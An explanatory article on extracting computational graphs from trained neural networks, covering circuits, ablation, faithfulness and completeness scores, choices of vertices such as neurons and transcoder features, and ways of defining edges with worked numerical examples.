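# Extracting computational graphs from trained neural networks

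## Neural networks as graphs: the terms needed

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small connected units. Training on data sets the strengths of the connections. Such networks write text, translate it and classify images. No programmer writes the procedure that a trained network follows, so researchers have to recover it from the network itself. One approach is to represent the network as a graph, with some of its parts as points and the influence of one part on another as arrows, and then look for the small piece of the graph that accounts for a particular behaviour. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained models compute.

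### Neurons, layers and graphs

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called the weight of that connection, adds up the products, adds another number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with one input, weight 2 and bias −1 has activation 5 when the input is 3, and activation 0 when the input is 0. Weights and biases stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input.

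A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side, and its activations serve as inputs to the next layer. EPFL's *Multilayer perceptrons*, a course page, has an example small enough to write out: one input x, a hidden layer of four neurons, and one output ŷ. In slightly simplified notation:

hₖ = relu(bₖ + wₖx), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

ŷ = g(c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + v₄h₄)

Here w and v are weights, b and c are biases, and g is the output neuron's activation function. The network has eight weights and five biases in total.

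A graph consists of vertices (called "nodes" in many papers) and edges that join pairs of them. An edge is directed if it runs from one vertex to another, and weighted if it has a number attached. With one vertex each for the input, the four hidden neurons and the output, the EPFL network has six vertices and eight directed edges, each weighted with a w or a v. A path is a chain of edges in which each starts where the previous one ended. Four paths lead from x to ŷ, one through each hidden neuron. A subgraph is a selection of the vertices together with some or all of the edges between them. For example, removing two hidden neurons and their edges leaves a subgraph of four vertices and four edges. The network's graph is acyclic, meaning that no path returns to the vertex where it started.

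This toy graph doesn't show which edges carry a signal on a given input. Even an edge with a large weight carries nothing if the neuron at its start has activation zero.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token occupies a position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned code for that token. A series of layers then changes the vectors, and the last step converts each vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token.

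Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much to take from each earlier position, then adds a transformed mixture of that information to the current one. An MLP layer is a small network of ordinary neurons like those above, and it processes each position separately.

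Neither type of layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the total after layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the attention layer, m(i) that of the MLP layer, and r(0) the embedding. The addition matters a great deal for graphs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that since the stream only sums, one can multiply the output weights of any layer by the input weights of any later one and get a "virtual weight" that links the two directly, however many layers lie between. In the EPFL network an edge joins neighbouring layers. In a transformer it can join any component to any later component.

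The number of possible edges therefore grows quickly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 in a transformer with two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first attention layer can receive input only from the embedding, the first MLP layer from two sources, and so on up to the output, which has five, so the total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The same network has 23 edges if the vertices also include the query and key computations, the parts of an attention layer that determine how much each position takes from the others. GPT-2 small, a real model but an old and small one, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, which gives the 156 possible vertices in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026).

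### Three meanings of "computational graph"

The phrase has at least three uses, and papers seldom say which one they intend.

To a programmer, a "computational graph" usually means the list of operations that a software framework records while it runs a network. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* describes the one in PyTorch, a widely used library, as a directed acyclic graph whose vertices are mathematical operations. The library follows this graph backwards to compute gradients (how much the result would change if an earlier number changed slightly), and it builds a new graph at every iteration. One vertex may be a matrix multiplication that covers thousands of neurons, and the graph doesn't show which of them mattered.

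The phrase can also mean the wiring that the architecture fixes, such as the 15 edges just counted. Training does not change this graph, and two models with the same architecture share it even if their abilities are entirely different.

Interpretability researchers want a graph of what a trained model does on given inputs. Its edges carry numbers that depend on what the model learned, and most of the edges that the architecture permits are negligible. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws a graph of this kind for a single prompt and a single output token. From here on, "computational graph" has this meaning. The term also includes the weight graph, whose edges come from the learned weights alone and not from any input, because a weight graph still describes one trained model rather than an architecture.

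### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subgraph that researchers think carries out a given behaviour. This usage goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied an image classifier. The vertices of its circuits were single neurons or combinations of neurons, and the edges were the weights between them. Later work on language models extended the term to circuits made of larger components, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what may count as a component.

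The standard example is a circuit of 26 attention heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in GPT-2 small and described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Some of the heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use that signal to reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit uses 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position.

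Researchers test a claim like that by ablating parts of the model and looking at the output. Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with a value that lacks the information the unit normally supplies. Three replacement values are common.

Zero is the simplest replacement for a unit's activation. Wang and colleagues object that it is arbitrary, since later parts of the network may rely on the unit's average activation as a sort of constant, and they found that using zero gave noisy results.

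Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that stays constant, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Every sentence in the Mary-and-John task repeats a name, and the circuit uses that repetition. An average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

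The replacement value can also come from another input. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers". One can run the model on the plural, save one neuron's activation, insert it into a run on the singular, and check whether "are" becomes more likely relative to "is". This method is called activation patching, resample ablation or interchange intervention. According to *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), its advantage is that the unit only takes values that it would really take on some input.

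The three are not interchangeable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested the Mary-and-John circuit and found that ablating with values from other inputs gave lower scores than ablating with means. The difference was statistically significant only for vertices, not for edges.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Two scores recur throughout the literature. Both need a metric m, most often the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, M∖C for everything outside the circuit, and ∅ for the empty circuit, where every unit under study is ablated. Then m(C) is the average value of the metric when only C runs normally and the rest is ablated. Marks and colleagues define

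faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

and completeness is the same score for what the circuit leaves out:

completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Completeness is easy to misread because a lower score means a more complete circuit. The score measures how much of the behaviour remains after the circuit is removed.

Suppose a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The logit difference in favour of "are" is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 for the circuit alone, and 1.2 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. Both formulas subtract m(∅), here 0.5, because an empty circuit would also reach that value.

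Wang and colleagues used the difference between the full model's score and the circuit's. Their full model scored 3.56 and their circuit scored 0.46 lower, so they concluded that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. That percentage matches the normalized score only if the empty circuit scores zero.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. For sentences that mislead the reader at first ("garden-path" sentences), *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit at 0.20 and another at 3.48. A circuit can score above 1 when it omits components that push against the answer, such as the heads Wang and colleagues found that reliably lower the score of the correct name. A score of 3.48 means the circuit behaves differently from the model, so it isn't a better result than 1.

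Faithfulness and completeness are separate scores because a circuit can do well on one and badly on the other. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One circuit alone has a faithfulness of 1. But when it is ablated, the other still produces the answer, so the first circuit's completeness is also 1, and only a score above 1 would be worse. Something close to this happened in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads they had identified as copying the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the role.

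Their own completeness test was stricter than the formula above. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K and the model without K should score about the same. A set of 26 heads has some 67 million subsets, so they tested only a sample. They found only small discrepancies for random subsets and for subsets made up of one class of heads, but a greedy search for bad cases found discrepancies of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. By that standard, the best-known circuit in the field is incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) still uses the stricter test, while Arora and colleagues use the simpler score, as Marks and colleagues do.

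Papers differ in how they define and name these measures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness as KL divergence, a distance between the output probabilities of the model and the circuit, where 0 is best. It also calls completeness "necessity". In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) use the term "necessity" too, but add a control by comparing the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random set with the same size and mix of components. The control seems useful because removing a piece of almost any network does some harm.

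### What an extraction has to settle

According to *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), people extract these graphs to describe or explain a model briefly and to predict or control it precisely. Olah and colleagues stress that a claim about a small circuit is falsifiable, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what an edit to the weights will change. Marks and colleagues used a circuit to correct a classifier of professions that had learned to rely on gender. They ablated the parts that a person judged irrelevant to the task, which raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%.

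Extracting a graph from a network always involves choices. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, warns that a circuit may reflect the abstractions researchers chose as well as the model's own mechanisms. Researchers make these choices at four points.

To draw a network as a graph, one must choose the vertices, which may be whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, or features learned by an auxiliary model. In Li and Subramani's models, using heads and MLP layers as vertices gives between 234 and 1,188 of them, while using MLP neurons gives between 229,376 and 350,208. The explanation tends to omit any component that is not a vertex. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running while they tested attention heads, yet GPT-2 small cannot do the task at all when the MLP layers after the first are ablated.

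The edges must also be defined. An edge can represent a learned weight, a correlation between activations, or an attribution, which estimates how much one unit contributed to another on a given input.

A graph may describe one prompt or an average over thousands. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two vertices. Patching uses a second input, which matters as much as the first. Mueller and colleagues observe that if the second input only swaps one name for a random one, the task under study becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

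The last step is to choose what to keep. Most methods score every vertex or edge and keep those above a threshold, but a threshold high enough to leave a readable graph can discard most of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues set theirs high enough to examine one grammatical circuit by hand, and that circuit had 86 vertices and a faithfulness of 0.21. To compare methods, Mueller and colleagues avoid picking a threshold. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and compute two areas from the resulting curve. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform well, and the area between the curve and 1 grows with any departure from the full model, including faithfulness above 1.

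## What counts as a vertex: layers, heads, neurons and learned features

The choice of vertices limits everything that comes after it, since an edge can only join parts that the graph already contains. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta, makes a convenient example. It has 32 layers, each with an attention block of 32 heads and an MLP block of 14,336 neurons, which gives these counts:

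| One vertex is | Vertices in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| an attention block or an MLP block | 32 + 32 = 64 |
| an attention head or an MLP block | 1,024 + 32 = 1,056 |
| an MLP neuron | 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 |
| a learned feature of the MLP outputs | 32 × 32,768 = 1,048,576 |

The last row covers one published set of features, which has eight features for every number in an MLP block's output. Features come from a separate training run, so researchers choose how many there are, while the architecture determines the other counts.

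### Layers and attention heads

A graph of 64 blocks fits on one page. It can show at what depth a behaviour arises, but not how.

Splitting attention blocks into heads lets researchers see which part of the model moves information from one token to another, as in the Mary-and-John circuit. But each MLP block remains a single vertex or is left out of the analysis, as it was for that circuit. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) attribute the preference for heads to the fact that considering every neuron of a large model is intractable. Ameisen and colleagues object to large components because each does many unrelated things across the text a model processes. A label that fits a head on one task may therefore be wrong on another.

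Coarse vertices sometimes work better than fine ones. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) trains neural networks to predict properties of another network from its graph. The paper's graph of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has 10,125 vertices and 1,405,184 edges at the finest level, 43 vertices and 50 edges with one vertex per layer, and 10 vertices and 9 edges with one vertex per block of layers.

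One experiment tested methods for recognising classifiers with a backdoor, which makes them give the attacker's chosen answer when an image contains a hidden pattern. The score was AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A network that used only the finest graph scored 0.98 on one kind of backdoor but 0.45 and 0.55 on two others. The best version processed the finest graph, merged it into the layer graph and continued from there, scoring at least 0.999 on all three. Even a predictor that used only summary statistics of each layer's weights scored at least 0.986. So these backdoors leave traces that are easier to detect at the scale of a layer than in individual weights. However, detecting a backdoor is much easier than explaining one, and a layer graph doesn't show which neurons respond to the hidden pattern.

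### Shared weights and token positions

Many networks use the same weights in many places, which complicates treating single neurons as vertices. A convolutional layer, the standard component of image classifiers, slides a small grid of weights over an image and computes a weighted sum at each location. For example, a layer with 3-by-3 grids might turn a 32-by-32 colour image with 3 channels (red, green and blue) into 16 channels of the same size. A vertex could be a whole channel or one channel at one pixel.

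With one vertex per channel, the layer has 3 + 16 = 19 vertices and 3 × 16 = 48 edges. With one vertex per channel and pixel, it has 19 × 1,024 = 19,456 vertices. Each of the 16,384 output vertices receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 edges, for a total of 442,368, or 424,128 without the edges from the border of zeros that such layers usually add around the image. The layer has only 432 weights, excluding biases, so each weight appears on about a thousand edges.

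In *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023), Lim, Maron and colleagues call the large version a "computation graph" and the small one a "parameter graph". "Unrolled graph" is a less confusing name for the large one. Their parameter graph has exactly one edge per weight, so this layer would get 432 edges, with nine parallel edges between each pair of channels. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues combine the nine into one edge, which gives the 48 edges above.

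Lim and colleagues prefer the parameter graph because the unrolled graph takes a lot of computation and is valid for only one image size. But the parameter graph cannot record that a filter responded only in the top left corner. They prove that a network given the unrolled graph can reproduce everything the original network computes on an input. They expect a similar result for parameter graphs with shared weights but leave the proof to later work.

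Transformers share weights too, since every token position passes through the same heads and neurons. Both papers on metanetworks leave the length of the text out of their graphs, which is the natural choice for a weight graph. A circuit for a particular prompt usually needs to distinguish between positions, and Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two positions as two vertices. Their prompts are sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have". This example has six positions, including the marker that opens every text, so Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons become 2,752,512 vertices.

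The extra vertices show where in the sentence a neuron matters, which a single vertex would hide. In the circuit for such sentences, neuron 12,056 in layer 19 responds to plural subjects. (Layers are numbered from 0 to 31, and neurons within each layer from 0 to 14,335.) This neuron appears three times, with an attribution of 0.151 at "secretaries", 0.037 at "near" and 0.091 at "cars", so it matters most at the subject. Across the whole circuit, the important neurons at the subject and the preposition are mostly in the middle layers and encode whether the noun is plural. Those at "cars", where the model has to predict the verb, are in very late layers and encode the number of the verb. However, a circuit with fixed positions only applies to sentences with the same layout.

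### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons seem a natural choice of vertex because they are the smallest parts on which the network's nonlinear function acts. Their edges can be ambiguous, though, because many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. If one neuron responds to both French text and baseball scores, an edge leaving it could stand for either, and a reader can't tell which from the graph alone.

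A likely cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and lets the concepts overlap. A layer of just two neurons is enough to show how this could work. Suppose it has to represent three concepts, and gives each one a direction in the plane whose axes are the two neurons' activations:

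A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a concept, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adds the products. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), so the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the later layer's output is correct. When A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are both about 0.5, half of what they should be. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. The first neuron helps represent all three concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic.

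The gain is far larger in wide layers. The directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, and Davies and Khakzar explain that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Concepts then interfere with each other to some extent, but the interference stays low as long as each concept is rare.

### Features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders

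If a concept is a direction and not a neuron, then a direction would make a better vertex. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that searches for such directions without anyone specifying the concepts beforehand. It takes a vector x of activations from the model, converts it into a much longer vector f of feature activations, and rebuilds x from f:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

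The matrices W and the biases b are learned, and g is a function such as ReLU. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the two-neuron example, an ideal SAE would learn three features with the directions A, B and C.

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model, but it doesn't explain how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. In a graph of SAE features, the path from one feature to the next can therefore still run through the original neurons. A transcoder replaces those neurons with sparse features that read the MLP's input and predict its output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 features each. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, whose features can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers.

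*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs on a model whose correct units are known, because each MLP layer is built to output a sum of a few vectors, one per active neuron. The transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's. Its vectors were also closer in direction to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. Because the true units were neurons, the test can't show whether transcoders recover concepts spread over many neurons.

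A feature's meaning is unknown at first, so a person or another language model has to look at the inputs that activate it most and propose one. Davies and Khakzar point out that this work must be repeated for every new dictionary, or set of learned features. Features also never reconstruct the network's activations perfectly, so feature graphs need error nodes for the remainder.

The size of the dictionary also affects what the features mean. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all twelve. The concept had split into several narrower features, and features seemed to become narrower still in larger dictionaries. In a related fault called absorption, specific features take over part of a general one, which can leave a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles.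 The number of vertices in a feature graph therefore depends on the dictionary size chosen for training as well as on the model.

### Small circuits of neurons

These problems might be worth accepting if circuits made of neurons were impractically large. Arora and colleagues tested whether such circuits are that large, using subject-verb agreement data from Marks and colleagues that pairs singular sentence openings with plural ones. Three of the four templates include a second noun that could be mistaken for the subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does".

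For each template, they computed an attribution for every unit on 300 sentence pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They kept the units with the highest attributions, replaced the rest with their means, and recorded faithfulness and completeness as the circuit grew. They did this in Llama 3.1 8B for several types of unit: MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream, and SAE features for the last three.

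Circuit size depends heavily on whether MLP activations or MLP outputs are counted as neurons. The activations are the 14,336 numbers that the neurons produce. The layer then multiplies them by a matrix to get 4,096 outputs, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons between neurons and features had used these outputs as the "neurons". When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, circuits became about 100 times smaller, even though there are 3.5 times as many activations as outputs.

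They attribute this to the nonlinear function acting on each activation separately, which encourages training to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. Each output, by contrast, mixes all the activations, and nothing in the architecture makes an output coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. Using activations or outputs as vertices also changes where the circuit appears in the model. The MLP outputs with the highest attributions are concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations occur throughout the model. Someone who looked only at outputs might conclude that agreement happens at the end.

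At this stage, SAE features still gave slightly smaller circuits than neurons because of how Arora and colleagues computed attributions. They had used integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, here ten, between the two versions of a sentence. When they switched to RelP, which needs only one backward pass through a simplified version of the model, the advantage of SAE features disappeared. About 200 neurons, roughly one in 2,300 of the model's MLP neurons, were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also did well when the method had no paired sentences, and in two Gemma 2 models.

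This is strong evidence that neuron circuits can be small, but the task is narrow. The graph also has no vertices for attention heads, which keep running while the MLP neurons are tested, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism.

A second experiment gave the chat version of the same model questions that take two steps to answer. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five likeliest next tokens, except for 12 neurons that they excluded by hand from all such circuits. This left 257 neurons. They picked 23 whose descriptions, written earlier by a language model, were especially meaningful, and sorted these into six groups: six neurons for "capital", six for "state", two for "Dallas", two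 for "Texas", four for "say a capital" and three for "say Austin".

Anthropic had already found the same six categories with transcoder features in a different model. Arora and colleagues call the match striking, but it is less so because they knew the earlier categories when they picked the 23 neurons. Some of the labels also fit loosely. For example, one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

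Steering the neurons gives better evidence than labelling them. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. Steering a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. The other 234 neurons in the Texas circuit belong to none of the six groups, and Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too big for a person to interpret easily.

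### The dispute over neurons and features

Anthropic's own comparison had favoured features over neurons. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and tried a range of thresholds. Transcoders gave a substantially better trade-off on every measure they used, including reconstruction, sparsity and automated scores of how interpretable the units were. Ameisen and colleagues still wrote that tracing circuits with neurons could produce useful insights.

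Arora and colleagues reply that Anthropic left out the most informative baseline, which is to run the same gradient-based tracing with neurons selected by attribution in place of transcoder features. Selecting neurons by an activation threshold removes those that fire weakly, even if the output depends on them. The objection is fair, but it doesn't overturn Anthropic's result, because the two groups measured different things. Anthropic measured how well a few active units can replace the MLP layers on varied text, while Arora and colleagues measured how few neurons account for one behaviour when the others stay at their average values.

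Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, come closer to a direct comparison. Working with Anthropic, they kept only the strongest few dozen neuron activations in each layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. This method did badly on its own, as Anthropic had found. But when they added a trained linear correction to the remaining neurons' output, the neurons matched the full model's predictions better than transcoders did. Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output more accurately, so some of what they reconstruct apparently has little effect on the model's predictions.

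Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder to interpret across the full range of activations. A neuron can therefore be easy to interpret as a vertex on a prompt where it fires strongly, but hard to interpret on one where it fires weakly.

Many features also closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call something a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, between 6% and 37% of features met this test, depending on the size of the model, but they accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the vertices in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders tested, and at most a third in early layers. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama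 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing the contributions of the transcoder features that match them cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The features that don't match a neuron are less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, and checked which features appeared in both. With about 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, 48% of them neuron features. Retraining the larger transcoders could therefore change most vertices in a graph built from them, even if the model under study stayed the same.

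The starting point strongly affects which features a transcoder learns, even when it isn't random. After training from a random start, 11% of features read from a direction close to some neuron's. When training started from the neurons' own directions, 92% did, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Two dictionaries can thus be equally accurate and still supply very different vertices, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which set is right.

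Transcoders did have a clear advantage on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then checked whether the text that activated each unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 76% of the phrases when the unit was a feature, and for almost none when it was a neuron. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated "red" more cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

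These results suggest starting with neurons in late layers and using features for early layers or very specific concepts. This advice may not apply to mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading open models and send each token through a few of many separate MLPs. The 13 transcoders in the main comparison all came from models without this design. In one mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons passed the two-word phrase test 20% of the time, far more often than in any other model tested.

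## What counts as an edge: weights, correlations and causal effects

After choosing the vertices, researchers need a number for the edge between each pair of them. Weights, correlations, ablations and gradients can each supply one, and they can disagree even about a very small network. Suppose two inputs, each between 0 and 1, feed three hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.1x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(0.1x₁ + 2x₂)

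h₃ = ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂ − 10)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 5h₃

The sum inside h₃ is at most 3 + 3 − 10 = −4, so h₃ never fires, and y always equals 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂.

### Weights

A weight edge is the absolute value of the weight between two units:

E(u, v) = |w(u, v)|

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, built graphs of this kind from image classifiers to look for clusters of neurons. When the vertices are the channels of a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights K joins each pair. Filan and colleagues add up the absolute values in the grid, which gives its L1 norm:

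E(u, v) = Σ |K(u, v)|

Many convolutional networks also use batch normalization, which divides each channel by its typical spread σ and multiplies the result by a learned factor γ. A channel with large weights may therefore have little influence. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by first multiplying the weights by γ/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant. For example, a grid of nine weights of 0.1 has an L1 norm of 0.9, but if σ is 3 and γ is 1.5, the edge drops to 0.45.

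In the three-unit network, the edges of h₁ add up to 2 + 0.1 + 1 = 3.1, as do those of h₂, while those of h₃ add up to 11. By weight, h₃ is the best connected hidden unit, but deleting it would never change the output because its bias of −10 keeps it inactive. These graphs leave out biases. They also leave out signs, so h₁ and h₂ look alike although they push y in opposite directions.

A weight edge can therefore support a claim about how strongly one unit would respond to another, but not about whether it ever does.

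### Correlations

Hod and colleagues also built graphs from activations. They ran the network on a set of images and used the squared Spearman correlation between two units as the edge:

E(u, v) = ρ(u, v)²

Spearman's ρ compares ranks instead of raw values, so it equals 1 whenever one unit always rises with the other, even if the relationship is curved. They used each unit's total before ReLU because they expected the size of a negative total to carry information too.

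Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the three-unit network vary independently and uniformly. The Pearson correlation, which is easier to work out by hand, is 0.67 between h₁ and y and −0.67 between h₂ and y, giving two edges of 0.45. The total inside h₃ has no correlation with y, so that edge is correctly zero. However, this total has a correlation of 0.74 with both h₁ and h₂, because all three depend on the same inputs. The silent unit h₃ therefore gets edges of 0.55 to two units in its own layer that it isn't connected to.

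Correlation edges also depend on the data. The correlation between h₁ and h₂ is 0.10 when the inputs are independent, but 1 in a dataset where x₁ and x₂ are always equal. A correlation edge can support a claim about whether two units tend to be active together on a given dataset, but not about whether one affects the other.

### Ablation

To find out whether one unit affects another, one can ablate the first and measure the change in the second. With ũ as the replacement value for u, the edge is

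E(u → v) = v(x) − v(x; u = ũ)

At the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units have activations of 2.05, 1.1 and 0, and y is 0.95. Setting h₁ to zero lowers y to −1.1, so its edge to the output is 2.05. Setting h₂ to zero raises y to 2.05, so its edge is −1.1. The edge from h₃ is 0.

The edges also depend on the replacement value. On uniform inputs, h₁ and h₂ both average 1.05. Replacing them with that average gives edges of 1.00 and −0.05, so h₂ looks nearly irrelevant, but only because its activation is close to the average. If the replacement values come from the input (0.5, 1), where h₁ is 1.1 and h₂ is 2.05, both edges are 0.95. The edge from h₂ has changed sign because h₂ still lowers y, but by less than it would on the other input. An ablation edge is evidence of a causal effect only for the inputs tested and relative to the chosen replacement.

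Interventions can also test whether an effect passes through a particular component. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a small open language model. They replaced a neuron's activation with the one it had on a sentence whose subject differed in number, and measured how far the model's preference between the singular and plural verb forms shifted. Then they repeated the intervention while blocking the change from passing through one attention head. The part of the effect that disappeared had travelled through that head.

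### Gradients

Ablation needs a new run of the model for every unit it tests. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them in one backward pass. The simplest estimate is activation times gradient:

E(u → v) = u(x) × ∂v/∂u

When there is a replacement value ũ, the gradient is multiplied by u(x) − ũ instead of u(x). The gradients of y with respect to the three hidden units are 1, −1 and 5, so the gradient alone would rank h₃ first. Multiplying by the activations gives 2.05, −1.1 and 0, the same values as ablation to zero. The match is exact because y is a linear function of the hidden units.

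| Edge to y | from h₁ | from h₂ | from h₃ | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute weight | 1 | 1 | 5 | the weights |
| squared correlation, uniform inputs | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | co-occurrence in the data |
| ablation to zero at (1, 0.5) | 2.05 | −1.1 | 0 | cause on this input |
| ablation to the mean | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0 | cause, relative to the average |
| patching from (0.5, 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | cause, relative to that input |
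| activation × gradient | 2.05 | −1.1 | 0 | estimated cause on this input |

Gradients are less reliable when the function is nonlinear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1. But f is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and attributes none of the change to x. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same problem in circuit discovery, where gradients can underestimate causally important edges.

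### Integrated gradients

The solution proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues is to average the gradient over a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In their example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1. They suggest approximating the integral with 20 to 300 steps along the path, each of which needs its own gradient.

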